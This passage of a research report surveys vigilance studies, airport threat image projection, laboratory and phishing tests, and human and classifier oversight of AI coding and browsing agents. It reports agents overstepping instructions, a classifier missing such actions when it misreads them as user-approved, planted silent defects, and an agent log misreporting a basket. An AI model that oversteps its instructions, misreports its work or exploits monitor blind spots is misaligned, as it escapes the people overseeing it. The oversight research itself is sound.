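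The usual advice to give people feedback needs qualifying, because the same analysis found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they were right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, which teaches people how rare targets are. The bursts probably worked because people received feedback only while targets were common, and kept expecting them to be common in the stretches that followed. An insurer that confirmed every correct approval could therefore make its reviewer less likely to object to the next draft. It would do better to give feedback mainly on planted errors, although this inference rests partly on comparing studies that differed in other ways.

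### Professionals and very rare targets

Training does not remove the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned the job. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, so harder images can't explain the difference.

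The frequency of each kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The claims reviewer may face the same difficulty, because even if one draft in a hundred contains an error, a particular error, such as a misread exclusion for one type of surgery, might appear once in several thousand.

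In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers planted known targets in a search for rare letters and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer of the rare targets. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind had appeared among the planted targets. An employer who plants wrong dates may therefore make a reviewer better at finding wrong dates but little better at finding misread exclusions.

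*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets in simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity compared with double screening.

A newer remedy is to change the question people answer. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had people pick out the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect without any training. A claims reviewer could similarly name the weakest point in each draft instead of deciding whether anything was wrong, which she could never do without looking. But naming a weak point would take longer than clicking "approve", and files are much slower to search than pictures.

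### An hour at the X-ray screen

Rarity makes people miss targets even when they are not yet tired. To find out whether their performance also declines during a task, researchers have to measure it over time.

EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Citing an airport security expert, Buser (2023) writes in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that this limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research like Mackworth's. Hardly anyone had studied how long professional screeners could sustain their attention.

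Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, asked 71 people to examine simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without a break. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart. In one session half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other only one in eight did.

Detection did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it. When threats were common, screeners found a larger share of them and also stopped more harmless bags. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up.

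The criterion also moved during those first 20 minutes. Screeners who saw few threats began to stop fewer harmless bags, and those who saw many began to stop more. The researchers had told the screeners in advance how common threats would be, but the screeners adjusted fully only after experiencing that frequency themselves. A manager who only tells reviewers that errors are more common than they think may therefore not change their behavior much.

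The conclusion about sensitivity depends on the measure used. The standard measure, d′, assumes that impressions of threats vary as much as impressions of harmless bags, as in the claims example. By that measure, screeners were better at telling threats from harmless bags when threats were rare, even though they were working faster. Buser and co-authors found this implausible and used a measure that lets impressions of threats vary more. They calibrated it from how each person's detections and false alarms changed between sessions, which more or less assumes that only the criterion moved. Caruso and colleagues relied on d′, so they could have missed a modest loss of sensitivity when targets are rare.

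The finding that detection held steady over the hour does not depend on this choice, because the share of threats found was itself stable. But the setting was favourable. In CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the research centre that ran the experiment, the researchers acknowledge that the screeners knew they were being tested, came from one airport, worked in quiet conditions and had to work for a full hour only once per session. Those who worked without breaks also reported slightly more stress (1.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4). Even the low rate of one threat in eight is far higher than the rate at a real checkpoint.

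### Four months at an airport

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed screeners at an international airport for 18 weeks. They randomly assigned some to work for up to an hour and the others for about 20 minutes. The analysis covered 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. The researchers measured detection with fictional threats that the X-ray machines add to images of real bags. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes this practice as common worldwide.

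The two groups found almost the same share of threats, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners viewed many images per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but at slower rates it held steady.

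Screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data from the last minutes of those sessions come disproportionately from people who still felt able to work. Screeners in this group worked for about 35 minutes on average, said that continuing became difficult after about 39, and considered about 32 ideal. They reported no more stress than the other group, perhaps because they could choose when to stop. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

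Both experiments weaken the case for a fixed 20-minute limit, at least for screeners in quiet rooms. Performance varied far more between screeners than time on task could explain, and workload seemed to determine whether time mattered at all. But screeners have to give an answer for every bag, whereas someone watching an AI agent's activity scroll past does not have to respond to each item and can miss a signal through a few seconds of inattention, as with Mackworth's clock. A 20-minute limit could still be reasonable for that kind of monitoring, even if it is too strict for baggage screening.

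### Overseeing a coding agent

Screeners also know roughly what a gun looks like, whereas an overseer of an AI agent often has to work out what could be wrong before she can look for it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two its code visibly failed a compulsory check. In the other two it introduced a silent defect that the check did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

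One task was to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, and the agent's defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers recorded how far people got in the 71 usable cases with a silent defect:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
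| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed another two defects without going through all of these stages, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Only six cases involved no extra checking. People missed the most defects when their checks were general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant.

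People had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they did not. They also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A larger share of that time was away from the keyboard, presumably spent reading or thinking, which an employer who measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes would miss.

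Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### Did visible failures make people more careful?

Participants did two rounds of three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often, though they were no more likely to check than before.

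By the second round, everyone had seen a visible failure, had practice, and been shown the results for their first three solutions. Seeing a failure does not seem to be enough to explain how people did in the second round, because they resolved 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. One participant said that learning about an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. The experiment cannot separate these influences.

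A visible failure may still have a brief effect. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the task, but they treat the result as suggestive. If it is right, one correct task from the agent is enough to remove most of the benefit of a visible failure, and planted errors would have to be quite frequent to keep a reviewer alert.

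Two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, so rarity can't explain these misses. Participants weren't working under an employer's speed quota, either. But some said they made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and people responsible for real software might check harder.

### A clearer display

If people do not know where to look, a better display might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer.

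The first study used the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. People found it tiring to read and missed small errors that changed the result. When they asked what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Only one of nine attempts at a simpler job, ordering a pizza, went wrong. That participant had added two side dishes to the order, and read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

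In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. A sensible-looking process seems to have reassured them even when the agent had carried out one of its steps badly. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable.

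The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

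An insurer might still want the faster interface because reviewers could use the time saved to check more files. The danger is that managers would raise the quota instead, and reviewers who felt surer of their decisions would have less reason to object.

### Exhaustion or lost motivation

Psychologists disagree about why people who start out willing to look stop doing it well. According to resource theory, paying attention uses up a limited supply, which runs down faster when the work is demanding. Motivational explanations hold that people could go on looking but gradually find it less worthwhile. In their simple forms, the two lead to different predictions about the remedies an employer might try:

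| Remedy | If attention is exhausted | If looking no longer seems worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for errors found | Little effect on a tired overseer | Better detection |
| Rest | Better detection afterwards | Little effect, except as relief from boredom |
| Planted tests | Show the decline without stopping it | Better detection, because looking pays off more often |

Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break fully restored detection fits the first column. So does the decline among airport screeners, which appeared only when they had many images to check. If boredom were the cause, as in another theory, the screeners should have done worst when they had few images.

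But the airport screeners also became faster over time and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues point out that exhaustion alone would not make people quicker. They prefer Rubinstein's theory that people protect their remaining attention, not necessarily deliberately, by spending less time on each image and reporting fewer threats. This is close to bounded rationality, with looking taking more effort as the session goes on. On that view, all three remedies could help, because rest would reduce the effort of looking, while pay and planted tests would give people more reason to look.

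The second column also has direct support. Stressing the importance of the task helped Kunar's volunteers, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect of rarity. The bursts of frequent targets also helped, though they offered neither rest nor extra money. Their success doesn't show that people had lost motivation, however, since someone who cares a great deal about finding errors will still object less often if she has learned to expect few.

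For short sessions of deciding about one item after another, the evidence favours expectations and saved effort over exhaustion as explanations for missed errors. The evidence is much weaker for a full working day, because the longest of these sessions lasted about an hour. The radar observers, who watched a screen for signals that might never come, remain a better guide to jobs that involve long periods of passive watching.

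Neither column describes most of the failures with the coding agent. Those participants were checking, and many were sure they had checked well enough. They would not have learned to test a refund from a bonus or a rest, but they might have learned it from seeing which defect they had missed.

The claims reviewer's employer could look for the pattern that Buser and colleagues found. If the reviewer speeds up during a busy afternoon, objects to fewer drafts and misses more planted errors, she is probably saving effort, and a smaller caseload or an earlier break is worth trying before offering her a bonus. If she misses the same kind of planted error when she is fresh and has plenty of time, she probably needs to learn what that error looks like.

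## Airports, laboratories and offices that test their own staff

Baggage screening is the best-documented case of an employer secretly planting errors in its staff's ordinary work. US clinical laboratories also have to pass tests, but they know which samples are the tests. Many offices send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, but these tests have produced much weaker results.

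### How an airport plants a weapon

Threat image projection, or TIP, grew out of a 1990 US law that required the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) described how the agency would test whether the method kept screeners vigilant and whether it could monitor them individually. They expected threats to work much better at irregular intervals than at fixed ones.

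In cabin baggage screening, software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag at a random position. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately sees whether the software put it there. If it did, she examines the bag again without the projection, because the passenger could still be carrying something dangerous. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she doesn't respond to a projected threat in time, she gets a message that she missed it. The system logs every hit and miss.

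Screeners of checked baggage can be tested in a more controlled way. They often work out of sight of passengers, so the system can show them images of entire fictional bags, including some harmless ones.

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to make threats seem more common, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. At the European airport they studied, the rate was 2.9%, or about one bag in 35. A screener there might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb.

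The screener learns from the feedback about misses she would otherwise never discover, but it can also mislead her. When the system reports that it projected nothing onto a suspicious bag, she may conclude that the bag is safe, even though it could still contain a real threat. Buser and colleagues therefore also recommend frequent covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint.

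Airports calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats she catches. EU rules require extra training for anyone whose rate falls below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their rates.

The research on TIP mostly concerns measurement. The main studies analyse the scores of screeners who all worked with TIP, so they cannot show how many real threats the same people would have caught without it. Hit rates at the airport in Buser's study rose over four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which could leave many in use for a long time.

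### How many tests make a fair score

A screener who catches 18 of 20 projected threats may be better than a colleague who catches 16, or she may have had easier images. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) checked whether such scores reflected ability by comparing each screener's hit rates on odd and even days. If they did, screeners who did well on odd days should also have done well on even days.

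The correlation between the two was only 0.33 after seven months among 333 cabin baggage screeners. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Nearly all the cabin screeners had scored close to the maximum, so the differences between their scores were mostly due to chance. The checked baggage images were harder. Each bomb also always appeared in the same position in a given bag, so the difficulty varied less by chance.

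Buser and colleagues returned to cabin baggage with far more data, about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This standard formula fitted the airport's data well, so it could be used to estimate how many images each screener would need over six months.

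| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, eighth half-year | Screeners with too few images, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. By the end of the study, four in five screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. More images were necessary because average hit rates had passed 90% and screeners' scores had bunched near the top. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens.

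Their formula concerns how well scores rank people, but an employer may also want to know how precise one person's score is. If the claims reviewer caught 80 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. At four planted errors a day, collecting 100 results would take 25 working days. Her employer could then judge whether she generally catches most errors, but not whether she needed a break on a given afternoon. To judge that, it would have to pool results from many reviewers and look for the hours when detection usually falls.

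### Whether the scores predict anything

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport. Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had odds of success about 1.5 times as high, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the larger study by Buser and colleagues is useful evidence that TIP scores reflect a real skill.

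The TIP scores were also too high, since screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real objects in covert tests. A score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real bombs. The covert tests do not measure the detection rate for real bombs either, because the airport's own staff chose the objects and where to hide them.

Part of the gap may come from images that look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

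Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that TIP still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they warn that screeners could start looking for signs of projection instead of for weapons. A screener who caught every image in the unrealistic third and 90% overall would be catching only about 85% of the realistic ones. That calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because an image that looks odd on careful inspection may not be recognizable as fake in the few seconds a screener spends on it.

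Screeners can also raise their hit rate by stopping more bags, and better images would not change that. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, the share of other bags that screeners stopped ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those bags did contain prohibited items, so these are not pure false alarm rates, but they suggest that screeners differed widely in how readily they raised the alarm. Including harmless test bags solves the hit-rate problem for checked baggage. An insurer could likewise secretly include some files that experts had already confirmed were sound.

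### Laboratories that know they are being tested

US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites this requirement and airports' threat image projection (TIP) as precedents for testing the people who review AI systems' work.

This is known as proficiency testing in the federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. For most of the tests the rules cover, an approved outside organisation sends each laboratory at least five samples three times a year. The usual pass mark is 80%, or four samples out of five, but blood grouping requires 100%. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to retrain its staff or stop offering that test.

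Fifteen samples a year can expose a faulty machine or a badly trained team, but they reveal little about occasional carelessness. A laboratory that got one sample in five wrong would still pass about 74% of rounds.

The staff also know which samples are the tests, so they could repeat a measurement or give the sample to their best technician. The rules are meant to prevent this by requiring laboratories to treat test samples exactly like patients' samples. They also forbid staff to compare results with other laboratories before the deadline or to send a test sample elsewhere for analysis. A laboratory that deliberately sends a test sample elsewhere can lose its certificate.

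In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control investigated how much it matters whether a laboratory knows that a sample is a test. They sent prepared urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories through methadone clinics, so that the samples seemed to come from patients. For samples containing cocaine, the best laboratory missed none and the worst missed all. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care over samples they knew to be tests. Their study predates the 1988 law and covers only one kind of laboratory, so it cannot show how large the difference is today.

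An announced test is still useful because it shows what a laboratory can do when it tries. An insurer could use an announced test to learn whether its reviewers know how to spot a misread exclusion, but it would have to hide the test to learn whether they look for such errors in their everyday work.

### Fake phishing emails

In a phishing test, an employer sends staff a deceptive email that is hard to recognize as a test. Anyone who follows its link or enters a password usually lands on a page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs. Security companies sell this as training, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

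*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each of the 19,789 employees in the study received one fake email a month. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, and in the fifth they saw only an error message.

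The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

One likely reason for the small benefit is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who finished an ordinary page of advice had no such advantage.

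Both groups received the same fake emails, so the study measured only the effect of the training page. It cannot show how people would have behaved if nobody had tested them. The hospital had also assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave training before the test instead of after a mistake. Each of the 12,511 employees at a US financial technology company had a lecture, a lecture with exercises or no training, and then received one fake email. Neither course had a detectable effect. But only 462 people had no training, so the comparison has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points and could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. The difficulty of the email again had a clear effect, with 7% of people clicking on emails that were easy to spot and 15%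 on hard ones.

### A reminder may do more than a lesson

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested several parts of the usual package separately. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some people who entered their details went straight to a training page. Others received no training but got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in a control group were never told that they had failed.

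| What happened after a failed test | People who failed at least once | Fell for two tests | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked at least as well as the training page, and people who received it clicked on fewer later links. Lain and colleagues conclude that employees benefit from being reminded that phishing exists, not from the lesson. Interviews fit this conclusion, since even the employees who failed most often said they found nothing new in the material. But the warning email also contained a mild threat and reached the employee's manager, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of worry. The figures for employees who fell for all three tests also depend on very few people, about ten in the control group and one in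 the training group.

Telling people the next morning that they had fallen for a fake email, and giving them a week to complete training, worked about as well as sending them to the training page at once. Promising a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email did not improve detection.

Some of the employees interviewed misunderstood the exercise. They believed that a real attack had reached them and that the training page meant the IT department had blocked it, so they learned that clicking is safe.

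Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a pattern consistent with this kind of false confidence. They analysed 17 rounds of tests on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one round, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

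Hydari and colleagues call this a phishing-test paradox, in which people become bolder after failing a test without harm. The effect was stronger when successive emails used similar tricks. It largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotion or told people clearly how to report a suspicious message. The researchers used past records and did not assign anyone at random, so their estimate may still partly reflect differences between careful and careless people.

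This can be reconciled with the Swiss experiment because the two studies make different comparisons. Hydari and colleagues compared people who clicked with people who did not, whereas Lain and colleagues compared people who had all failed a test and varied what happened next. Failing could make people slightly bolder while a warning afterwards makes them more careful.

### The most favourable phishing results

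*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement. Over a year, more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies each received up to ten fake emails. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

Compulsory training might explain the difference from the hospital, where people could close the page. But everybody in the European study was in the same programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The share of recipients fooled also ranged from none to 36% depending on the email, so a change in the mix of emails could move the monthly average a good deal.

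Tóth and colleagues also cite the finding that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again, but chance would produce roughly the same result without any learning. The average failure rate over the year was 5.1%. If everyone had that same chance of failing each of ten emails, about 78% of those who failed would do so only once. An insurer could also mistake chance for learning if most reviewers who missed a particular kind of planted error never missed it again, and it didn't check how often it had tested them on that kind.

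### What separates the three

| | Airport TIP | Laboratory proficiency tests | Phishing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% to 4% of bags | Usually five samples, three times a year | Often about one email a month |
| Can staff recognise a test? | Sometimes | Yes | Often not before clicking |
| Who gets feedback? | Screeners, at once, after hits and misses | The laboratory, after each round | Usually only people who fail |
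| Usual consequences | Retraining, sometimes rewards or penalties | Retraining or limits on testing | Varies from none to compulsory training |

Airports, laboratories and offices differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish which feature matters most. They also define success differently. TIP's best result is that its scores predict performance in covert tests, while researchers judge phishing programmes by whether people improve, which is harder to achieve. Nobody has shown that TIP would meet that standard.

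The largest practical difference is probably how often staff are tested. Screeners at the airport in Buser's study each saw an average of 345 projected threats in half a year, or about 13 a week. An office worker who gets one fake email a month has little reason to expect one in the next message. Lain and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days, so the effect of one monthly test may wear off just as the next arrives. Monthly testing also gives the employer only 12 results per person a year, far too few for a reliable individual score.

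Screeners also have to examine every bag, whereas employees read email to get other work done. An employee who never opens the fake message passes the test without detecting anything. The claims reviewer is more like the screener because she has to approve or refuse each file, so if she approves one with a planted error, she has clearly missed it.

A realistic test avoids the inflated scores that TIP seems to produce, but if it is far too easy or too hard, the failure rate mostly reflects the choice of test. An employer can compare this month's miss rate with last month's only if it knows that the planted errors were equally difficult.

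The evidence for immediate feedback is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Swiss experiment found no advantage over telling people the next day, though its participants faced only three tests. A screener handles so many bags that she would hardly remember yesterday's, and a claims reviewer would probably struggle to remember yesterday's files. But the reviewer, unlike the screener, could reopen the file the next morning, so next-day feedback might suit an error that takes five minutes to explain.

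### When the test becomes the problem

If the score counts only hits, the easiest way for staff to improve it is to object more often. Airports would then do more hand searches and have longer queues, and insurers would delay or wrongly refuse more claims, which harms patients. Staff may also learn to recognize planted errors, or warn one another that tests are under way. Tóth and colleagues divided employees into 30 groups partly to make such warnings less likely.

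The people who run the tests also have incentives. A security team whose managers want a lower click rate could lower it by sending test emails that are easier to recognize. At the company Rozema and Davis studied, switching from hard emails to easy ones would have cut the rate by more than half without making anyone more careful. An insurer could avoid this problem by having someone outside the claims department choose the planted errors.

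Penalties cause another problem when scores depend heavily on luck. Suppose the insurer retrains any reviewer who catches fewer than 80% of planted errors, and one reviewer's true rate is 85%. She has about a 12% chance of falling below the line through bad luck alone with 50 tests, and about a 2% chance with 200. If she could lose a bonus or her job over a low score, she would have good reason to fear a short run of tests, and to object to doubtful files she would otherwise have judged sound.

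After a low score, the insurer could plant more errors in her files for a few weeks and mix in some files it knows to be sound. If her miss rate stayed high, it could train her on the errors she had missed.

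## AI systems as first monitors, with people behind them

Companies that run AI agents increasingly have another AI system check the agents first and pass only the doubtful cases to people. An AI monitor doesn't tire, and it saves people from reading thousands of harmless steps. But the people see only what it flags, so they can correct its false alarms much more easily than its misses.

### Approval prompts

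Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users did not approve everything, as they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. However, a plan is easier to read than a command, and people can dislike it for reasons unrelated to safety. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive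 sessions began with the permission checks off.

Anthropic directly measured how often people miss dangerous commands, using what was effectively a planted test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more earlier requests they blocked only about 5%. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

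The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue, though tiredness may be only part of the explanation. After fifty harmless requests, people also learn to expect another harmless one, as in the experiments on rare targets.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved something dangerous. A developer protecting a company's database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more code changes. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

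### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic has made this classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for individual and team customers. Claude Code can read files and edit files in its own project without a check. The classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

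In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. A person would probably avoid this kind of error more easily than a machine, since users know what they meant.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. That person sees few requests, all from sessions where something already looks wrong, so rarity should be less of a problem. But if the classifier lets a dangerous action through, the agent carries it out.

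Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

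In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that this advice will help most when the high-stakes request does not follow fifty routine ones.

### How developers check agents' work

Approval prompts are only one part of overseeing an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about everything they did to keep software agents on track. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

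One reason developers did not monitor the agents live was that they had divided the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Reviewing the results was harder because agents produced a great deal of code. Each time a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change something elsewhere, so the developer had to read everything again.

Many of them therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. When the agent used a programming language or library they did not know, some simply trusted it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as bounded rationality and regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. But some of the shortcuts are risky. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, code could pass a compulsory check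 and still contain a serious defect.

Developers also read code more carefully when errors had greater consequences. One participant read and approved every line meant for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that person's knowledge of the code. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is roughly what Holstein and colleagues' threshold predicts, since the first developer had more to lose from an error.

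The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews can show which shortcuts developers use, but not how common each one is or how many errors it lets through.

### When more requests make oversight worse

If reviewers become less careful as they receive more requests, a company might catch more dangerous actions by sending them fewer requests. Turan (2026) models this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, an automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many requests that they start approving dangerous actions.

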